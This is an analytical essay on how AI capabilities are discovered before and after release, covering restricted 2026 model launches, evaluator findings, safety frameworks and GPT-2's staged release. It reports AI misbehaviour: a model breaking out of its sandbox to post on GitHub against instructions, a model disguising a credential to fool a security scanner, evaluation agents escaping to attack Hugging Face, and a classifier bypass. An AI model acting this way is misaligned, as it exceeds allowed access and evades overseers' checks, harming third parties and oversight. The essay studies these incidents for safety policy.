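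People adapt their requests to the model they have. Someone whose chatbot has failed at chess three times will probably stop asking it to play. Old conversations are therefore likely to contain too few requests that were slightly too hard for the old model, which are the ones that would reveal a new model's capabilities. OpenAI names this adaptation as a major concern.

The small error from changed prompts doesn't settle whether early users find capabilities before developers do, because it concerns average rates of known misbehaviour in two fairly similar models. If one user in 100,000 had invented a new use for GPT-5.4, those averages would hardly have changed. Williams and colleagues also warn against applying their result to a sudden jump in capabilities.

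The main study would have missed several of the discoveries that users made with earlier models. It left out attached files, so it couldn't have shown that o3 could locate photographs. It would also have missed Slatton's chess discovery, because he sent his games to a completion model rather than to ChatGPT. The study simulated only one reply per conversation, whereas Liam Price needed more than 20 follow-up prompts for one of his Erdős problems. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but it was estimating how often models misbehave, which may depend much less on a user's persistence than discovering a capability does.

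Grading would be harder too. A model can often recognise a lie by comparing the reply with the reasoning behind it, but it needs some other way to check whether a proof is correct or an anonymous text is attributed to the right author. Simulation would probably work best for tasks such as programming, where a developer could replay requests that the old model had failed and test the new model's code by running it.

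The simulation would usually miss rare discoveries. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If one conversation in ten million contained a prompt that revealed some skill, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, while a billion real conversations would include about 100. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate afterwards. But to find an unknown skill this way, the developer would first have to guess which conversations might reveal it, so users may still find skills that the simulation missed.

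## Restricted releases in 2026: Claude Mythos, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will think of doing with a new model, so at some point a developer has to let people use it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly released models to a selected group first. Their main concern each time was the model's skill at breaking into computer systems, which they already knew about. Discovering other capabilities was a lesser aim at best. But these releases gave capable outsiders access before the public had it, so they are a good place to look for things the developers had missed.

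| Model | First access outside the company | Who got the restricted version | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | About 50 organisations, and about 150 more from June | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | A small number of trusted partners (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | About 20 organisations | 9 July |
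| GPT-6 Astra | September | A small group, for the advanced cyber functions | September, without those functions |

### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic says that by the time of the announcement the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

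Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview to hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is a clear example of a developer finding an unplanned capability before its customers could. But Anthropic already tested its models for hacking ability, which made this skill easier to find than a completely unknown one.

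Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos to the public, although its safety policy didn't require this. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits, and its terms allowed the partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

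Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

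Meanwhile, Anthropic had spent a few months using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are confirmed at the same rate, the scan will have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

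The partners' larger total doesn't show that they were better at eliciting the model's abilities, because they had their own engineers and could search private code that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also gives no comparable check of the partners' 10,000 findings. Cloudflare's team thought the model had a better false alarm rate than human testers, but that is one partner's judgement of its own results.

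Anthropic knew in April that Mythos Preview could find flaws like the one in Cloudflare's software, so that finding does not reveal a new capability. The partners applied the model's known skill to more code, providing evidence of how well it worked on large private systems and developing better ways to use it. The partners and Anthropic wrote reusable instructions for the model. Anthropic now offers these to other customers' security teams, along with a scaffold that maps a company's code, runs several agents to search it and sorts their findings. These tools can also improve the results people get from weaker public models, so some of the lessons from Glasswing about elicitation apply beyond Mythos.

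The use closest to unexpected in the update was at a bank, where the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This was a different task from searching code, but someone at Anthropic very likely expected that a strong model could recognise fraud.

The head start also improved security less than one might expect from the number of discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. It was still early in the 90 days the industry normally allows for repairs, so the proportion fixed was bound to rise. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers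 of power, water and healthcare.

### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The most informative outside test came from UK AISI, which had early access to Mythos Preview as an evaluator. AISI had built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network for practising attacks. An attacker starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

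AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts.

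Two equally good versions could quite often differ by three successes in ten attempts, so the increase from three to six is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing alongside the results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and the April version never did. AISI had warned against reading much into the April failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never had a proper chance to attack the industrial part.

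AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what AI can do, even if the developer announces nothing new. An evaluator's report based on sound tests can therefore be out of date within weeks.

The inference budget mattered at least as much. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks by Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners pay $25 per million input tokens and more for output, so a 100-million-token attempt would cost them at least $2,500 before any discounts. An evaluator running hundreds of attempts would find that expensive, but a criminal gang with one valuable target would not.

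A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. It normally tests models on shorter hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. With that budget, AISI estimated that the best current models could complete tasks that take a person roughly two hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI had deliberately accepted this elicitation gap to keep results comparable across years.

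It is less clear how much more a budget above 100 million tokens would have revealed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven earlier models, found that scores kept rising across all the budgets it tested. In April AISI expected Mythos Preview's scores to keep rising too. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* later found that the newer checkpoint's progress on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average still short of all 32 steps. For this model and this range, AISI may have come close to the most its simple scaffold could achieve.

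Anthropic knew that Claude Mythos could discover flaws and write code to exploit them. AISI showed that the model could also connect dozens of such steps into one long attack, and measured how often it succeeded. This was new to the public, and perhaps to Anthropic. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-protected company.

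### Fable 5 and the bypass

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everybody.

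According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Outsiders found a safeguard bypass so quickly that the government had acted on their report by the third day after release. But they had not found a capability unknown to Anthropic, which was offering Mythos 5 to its partners because it knew how good the underlying model was at hacking.

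If users discover a capability that the developer didn't know about, the developer's risk assessment is wrong, and it may have to repeat its tests and reconsider who should have the model. After a bypass, the assessment may still be right, and the developer has to repair the safeguard. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

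The danger of a bypass depends on what it gives access to. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the researchers had reached nothing that people couldn't already get elsewhere. The same method would have been far more dangerous if it had opened up the skills that only Mythos 5 possessed, even though Anthropic already knew about those skills.

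Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion and ran the comparison itself. Anthropic adds that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and also found them very strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. The decision to lift the controls is consistent with Anthropic's account, but it could also reflect a political settlement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

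Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still need to do, and how easily someone else could find or copy it. Scoring the first would require testers to run the same request on weaker models before raising an alarm, which would have taken a few hours at most in this case.

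### GPT-5.6 Sol: twenty partners, thirteen days

OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 Sol while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and on 26 June opened it to a group of partners whose names it had given to the US government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models before release, but the restrictions on Sol went further. The Next Web (2026) describes the launch as the first by an American company under an access list managed by the government, which approved each customer separately.

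*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved to use the model. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that they used it through Amazon's cloud service.

OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reports. It accepted the restriction as the best route to a wide release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a process that could be repeated for later models. The objection is partly commercial, since OpenAI earns nothing from customers it is not allowed to serve. It is also reasonable, because a government can hardly approve customers one at a time for a product with millions of users.

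OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The main change was who could use it, since approving customers individually no longer made sense. OpenAI had spent several weeks before the preview testing the model's safeguards for weaknesses, and planned to continue during it. But 13 days is very little time for a partner to connect a new model to its systems, notice something odd, report it and wait for OpenAI to test a fix.

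The preview can't be credited with discovering any capability. Before the partners started, OpenAI had announced that Sol's largest gains were in cybersecurity, especially in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. One well-documented elicitation gap in Sol, on the ARC-AGI-3 games, came to light when OpenAI wondered why an outside tester's score was so low. The approved partners may have discovered something and told only OpenAI, but outsiders can't ask them without knowing who they were.

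### GPT-6 Astra

In August, while OpenAI was still developing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework. In September, OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave the full cyber functions only to a small group. As with Mythos Preview, the developer had found the capability that led to the restriction.

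The same August statement mentions an incident that outsiders noticed first. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other.

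Hugging Face's experience shows that a developer can run a model, and even test its hacking ability, without noticing the most important thing the model does. Hugging Face raised the alarm four days before OpenAI did, even though it could see only the damage and OpenAI had the agents' messages and logs the whole time. This is not an example of discovery by a customer or a volunteer tester, however.

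Outsiders with early access to Astra made more ordinary findings. Epoch AI got it to solve five open Erdős problems, and ARC Prize's tests showed how much its puzzle scores depended on the harness. OpenAI already knew that Astra was good at mathematics and puzzles, so both findings added detail about known abilities. Anthropic kept its two-version arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

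### Internal use as a head start

Many employees had already used these models before any partner saw them, and this internal deployment has become a substantial form of elicitation. If 1,000 employees each use a new model for five hours a day over six working weeks, they use it for 150,000 hours in total, compared with the 160 hours that testers had in the first phase of the blind sandbagging experiment. Employees also use the model for real work, and the company can record everything the model does.

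OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May.

One example comes from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI was using the contest as an internal evaluation, and the model found a real improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on Slack, the company's chat service, but under the contest's rules entrants are supposed to post on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it from reaching outside systems. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its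 result on GitHub.

Earlier models had given up at that point. This model differed partly in behaviour, since it kept going when it should have stopped, and partly in capability, since it was able to break out of the sandbox. A ten-minute test would have shown neither difference. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest, produced one of those entries. Some outsiders therefore learned what OpenAI's private model could do because it had escaped.

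In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

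Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. Before letting staff use the model widely in February, it spent 24 hours testing for dangerous behaviour, the first time it had done so at that stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed. Long sessions connected to a network had been hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic had improved the model in response before partners received it in April.

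These cases support the view that developers often find a model's capabilities before the public does. But employees found the problems by using the model, much as outside users do, after the planned tests had missed them. Developers may be ahead of the public more because they have earlier access than because they have better tests.

A company can also collect the evidence and overlook it. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation, and discovered a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident dated from January, so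 Anthropic had held the record for about seven months. It might have taken longer to find the incident if it hadn't been preparing the data for METR.

In its September report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cyber evaluations. Employees can also overestimate a model's capabilities. In the first weeks of internal use, some at Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that didn't hold up on closer inspection.

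Employees of an AI company also work mostly on programming and research, so even months of internal use may reveal little about a model's other skills.

### Objections to small groups

Park complained in *The Federal Gate* that most developers were shut out of the Sol preview and that the names of the 20 or so partners weren't public. Keeping the names secret is hard to justify as a way of protecting the model, since Anthropic named many of its Glasswing partners without obvious harm. It also prevents anyone from judging whether the group was suited to finding problems, because twenty banks would be very different testers from twenty hospitals, universities and software firms.

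Even the larger Glasswing group includes only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimates will need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so an organisation that gets access after that will have had no head start.

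Restricted access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. Anthropic intends Glasswing to favour defenders over attackers, and choosing companies whose software millions of people depend on serves that purpose well. But small security firms left off the list compete with the large ones on it, and other cloud providers compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a government approves the customers, companies may also suspect that political favour affects the choice. Neither problem justifies giving everyone a powerful hacking tool on the first day, but both get worse the longer the restriction lasts.

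The greatest weakness of restricted releases for finding unknown capabilities is that fewer people are looking, and they are looking for the same thing. Glasswing's results show that about 50 organisations can find very many flaws when they know what to search for, but the terms of access allowed them to do little else. Those terms would have prohibited Kelsey Piper's test of whether Claude could recognise her unpublished drafts, and Liam Price's prompt about primitive sets.

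## What safety frameworks and law require of capability testing

Safety policies like Anthropic's describe how a company should test a model before release, though Anthropic's didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define thresholds, levels of capability that call for extra protection, such as being able to help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model that tests below a threshold can go on sale without that protection, so if users later get it to perform above the threshold, the protection will be missing.

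### Anthropic's margin

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The buffer meant that a model with six times the effective compute of the tested one should still fall below the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting alone was equivalent to more than a sixfold gain for Google's PaLM on school mathematics, so leaving it out of a test could have used up the whole buffer. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting or the equally basic technique of taking the best of several answers. Its tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic nevertheless believed the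 risk of greatly underestimating capabilities was low.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both numbers because specific methods go out of date and nobody could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before a complete rewrite, required testers to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to represent realistic attackers. They had to assume that someone might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested versions without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

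Anthropic now described the margin in words. A model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. Anthropic conceded that such future gains were very hard to estimate. But if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding stronger safeguards without having established that they were necessary.

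Version 3.0 of February 2026 replaced all this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets no standard for elicitation, adds no margin to test results and doesn't require a new test when elicitation improves. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its evidence on the capabilities of all its publicly deployed models and its reasons for considering the risks justified. Anthropic may well still test as thoroughly as before, but it no longer makes detailed commitments to do so.

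GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The lapses of the first year support that view. GovAI also notes that the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

In its current policy, Anthropic aims to make its own testers better at finding safeguard bypasses than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This is one of its plans for models that could automate AI research. The policy includes no similar goal for finding capabilities.

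### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks testers to approximate the most that the adversary in a given threat scenario could get out of the model. They use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that rarely refuses. Whether they also fine-tune the model depends on the access users will have, so they would do it before releasing open weights but not necessarily before offering the model through ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter about fine-tuning because it assumed that someone might steal the weights and fine-tune them.

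OpenAI regards any one-time test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It promises to allow for this uncertainty but doesn't say how large an allowance it will make. Under the framework's separate provision for sandbagging, OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true ability.

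Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level, which should give warning early enough that a model won't reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For example, if the critical level corresponds to 80% on some test and scores tend to rise by about 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70% would be just early enough, and one at 65% would leave a little room for gains from a better scaffold. Google can move the alert or test more often if progress speeds up, but it publishes no minimum gap between the alert and the critical level.

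Google's testers try to use suitable scaffolds and enough computation to judge the systems that people are likely to build with the model. The framework doesn't explicitly require them to fine-tune the model or test a version without refusals. Google acknowledges more plainly than the other companies that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than its own staff and can learn from how much its models speed up their work.

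Google may also skip the full assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. This is sensible if the group really is small and careful, but those testers could be using the model before anyone has measured its dangerous capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the update's tighter security but criticises the framework's continued reliance on the company's own judgment.

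### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

The code's Safety and Security chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and use scaffolds and tools equivalent to those it is expected to be used with. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, prompts and larger inference budgets. Evaluation teams should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

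The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for testers failing to bring out the model's full capabilities and for capability improvements after the assessment. The code doesn't specify its size, so two companies could apply very different margins and both claim to comply.

Companies still write much of the detail themselves. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't prescribe how to elicit a model's capabilities.

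| Rules | Whose skill testers must match | Fine-tuning and versions without refusals | Margin | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Realistic attackers | Both required | Room for widely accessible improvements | Uses their findings when available |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Up to 30 days to review some reports, with no required access to the model |
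| OpenAI | The adversary in the threat scenario | Few refusals always, fine-tuning if users could do it | Allows for uncertainty, without a number | When deeper testing is warranted, available and feasible |
| Google DeepMind | People likely to build systems with the model | Not specified | Early alert, without a public number | Where appropriate |
| EU code | People who might misuse the model | Fine-tuning among the listed methods, fewest safeguards where available | Must allow for missed capabilities | Required with some exceptions, usually for at least 20 business days |

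### A better scaffold two months later

Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting as the sign that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Its new model scores 57%, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards. Two months later, an outside researcher publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score to 64%.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would already have had to argue, at a score of 57%, that only a surprising advance could add three points. That would have been hard to believe, because scaffolds had produced much larger gains on other tests. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, the model would have had the stronger safeguards from the start, and the new scaffold would have changed little.

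If Anthropic had accepted the 57%, the scaffold alone wouldn't have required an immediate new test. The policy called for a new test when six months' worth of elicitation improvements had accumulated, and testers would ideally finish it within about a month. The result could therefore have come five months after the scaffold, though the official responsible for the policy could have ordered a test sooner. Once the test showed that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to strengthen the safeguards, use temporary measures such as blocking some answers, or replace the model with a weaker one.

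Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would have to discuss whether it believed the model had crossed the threshold in its next Risk Report, which could come up to six months after the previous one. The policy requires an analysis between reports only for certain new or internally deployed models, so a better scaffold for an old model would not trigger one. For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards such as classifiers, but it has no explicit duty to repeat the test with the new scaffold.

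OpenAI has promised to follow changes in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed", which sets no deadline. A significant new feature requires fresh testing if it makes the earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI would probably have to test the model again if it built the scaffold into ChatGPT, but it isn't clear that it would have to if someone else used the scaffold.

At Google, the original score of 57% might have set off the alert and led to a closer look before release. If it hadn't, the framework's rules for repeating the full assessment wouldn't require a repeat now, because they apply to new versions of a model and this one hasn't changed. Google could still act on what it learned from monitoring the released model, and says it strives to do so.

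The EU code is stricter. A company must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. A published result of 64% would surely be such grounds. The company would have to reassess the risk within a reasonable time and, if it found the risk unacceptable, add protection, restrict access or take the model off the market.

The example assumes that somebody notices the scaffold. The scaffold's author might never run it on a biology test, and a group that keeps its scaffold private would trigger none of these rules. A margin applied before release helps in those cases too, which is a good reason to have one even if nobody can calculate the right size.

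### How much time and access evaluators get

The 20 business days in the EU code are a guide to what is adequate, not a fixed minimum, and they apply to a company's own evaluators as well as outsiders. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which is far less. The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or when a company has searched in time but found no qualified evaluator.

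In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for safety tests, when it used to give them several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation saves time on known tests, but it doesn't replace people trying new ones over a longer period.

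METR had about three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that spring. It wrote that its testing was relatively short and used simple scaffolds, and that it expected better results with more elicitation. Three weeks is close to the code's standard, so more time alone may not be enough. Evaluators also need to see the model's reasoning, run a version without refusals, and get help from the company's engineers when a scaffold fails.

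None of the company policies guarantees outsiders a minimum period with a model before release. Anthropic's current policy gives 30 days to experts who comment on a Risk Report, but they don't necessarily test anything. The policy requires this review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information.

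In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could start testing a model during training and continue through internal deployment, instead of receiving a finished model a week before launch. They could also notice results that staff had overlooked, such as the incident Anthropic found in its own records only while preparing material for METR.

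How much the pledges improve elicitation will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to do and publish. An evaluator who can read test reports but can't run a new scaffold adds little to elicitation. Evaluators could also become less independent if the company can end the arrangement whenever it dislikes a finding. Anthropic already bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, and it lets reviewers publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. The same conditions would be a reasonable minimum for embedded evaluators.

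Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American review under the June executive order, by contrast, is voluntary.

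These powers make the code's vague terms more important, because "state of the art" and "adequate time" mean little until a company has to defend a particular test to a regulator who can repeat it. The Commission will need its own skilled testers, because an official using a plain prompt would be no better at finding a hidden capability than the company's testers were.

### The case against longer tests

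Developers respond that testing has drawbacks too, since people have to wait for a useful model, and in cybersecurity the delay can leave them less safe. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in Firefox. If Anthropic had held the model back for another three months of tests, those flaws might have stayed open three months longer, and an attacker might have found them with a competitor's model.

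Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Google DeepMind says that some of its precautions have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. These are good arguments for common rules such as the EU code, but less convincing reasons for one company to give evaluators only a week, because a short delay to a single model seldom decides who leads the industry.

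The argument from defence also depends on the field. In its framework, Google gives automated cyber-defence as a reason not to demand even stricter security for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that there was no clear reason to expect defences against biological and similar weapons to improve enough to offset the danger. Waiting a month for a better biology test therefore harms defenders much less than waiting a month to fix their software.

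Longer tests don't always have to delay a release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about 30 business days before the company announced it, and outside evaluators could have had their 20 days during that period. The model was still changing, so someone would have had to repeat the most important tests on the final version, but the evaluators would already have had a working scaffold by then.

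## Choosing the size, length and reversibility of release stages

After testing a model, a developer has to decide who gets it next, how long to wait before giving more people access, and whether it could withdraw the model later. OpenAI made these decisions in public in 2019 with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam, so it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It called this an experiment and promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

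OpenAI's plan for a series of releases came in May, when it released a version with 355 million parameters and began using the term "staged release". It wanted to give people time to study the models and discuss their effects on society, and to look at the results of each release before making the next. Selected research partners got the two larger models early. The public got the version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

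By then, people in a Cornell University survey had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse but admitted it couldn't know of every threat.

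The partners produced much of this evidence, and they could have done so without any public release. The public stages did reveal at least one use that OpenAI hadn't listed in February. OpenAI records that Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool, was running on GPT-2 by July. But until the last stage, public users could not have discovered a skill that only the full model had. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) adds that the smaller models were worse at everything, so holding back the larger ones was a very imprecise way to prevent harmful uses.

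Critics doubted that OpenAI could withhold GPT-2 for long. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the machine-learning group fast.ai, estimated that someone could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own full-sized version (*OpenGPT-2*) while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

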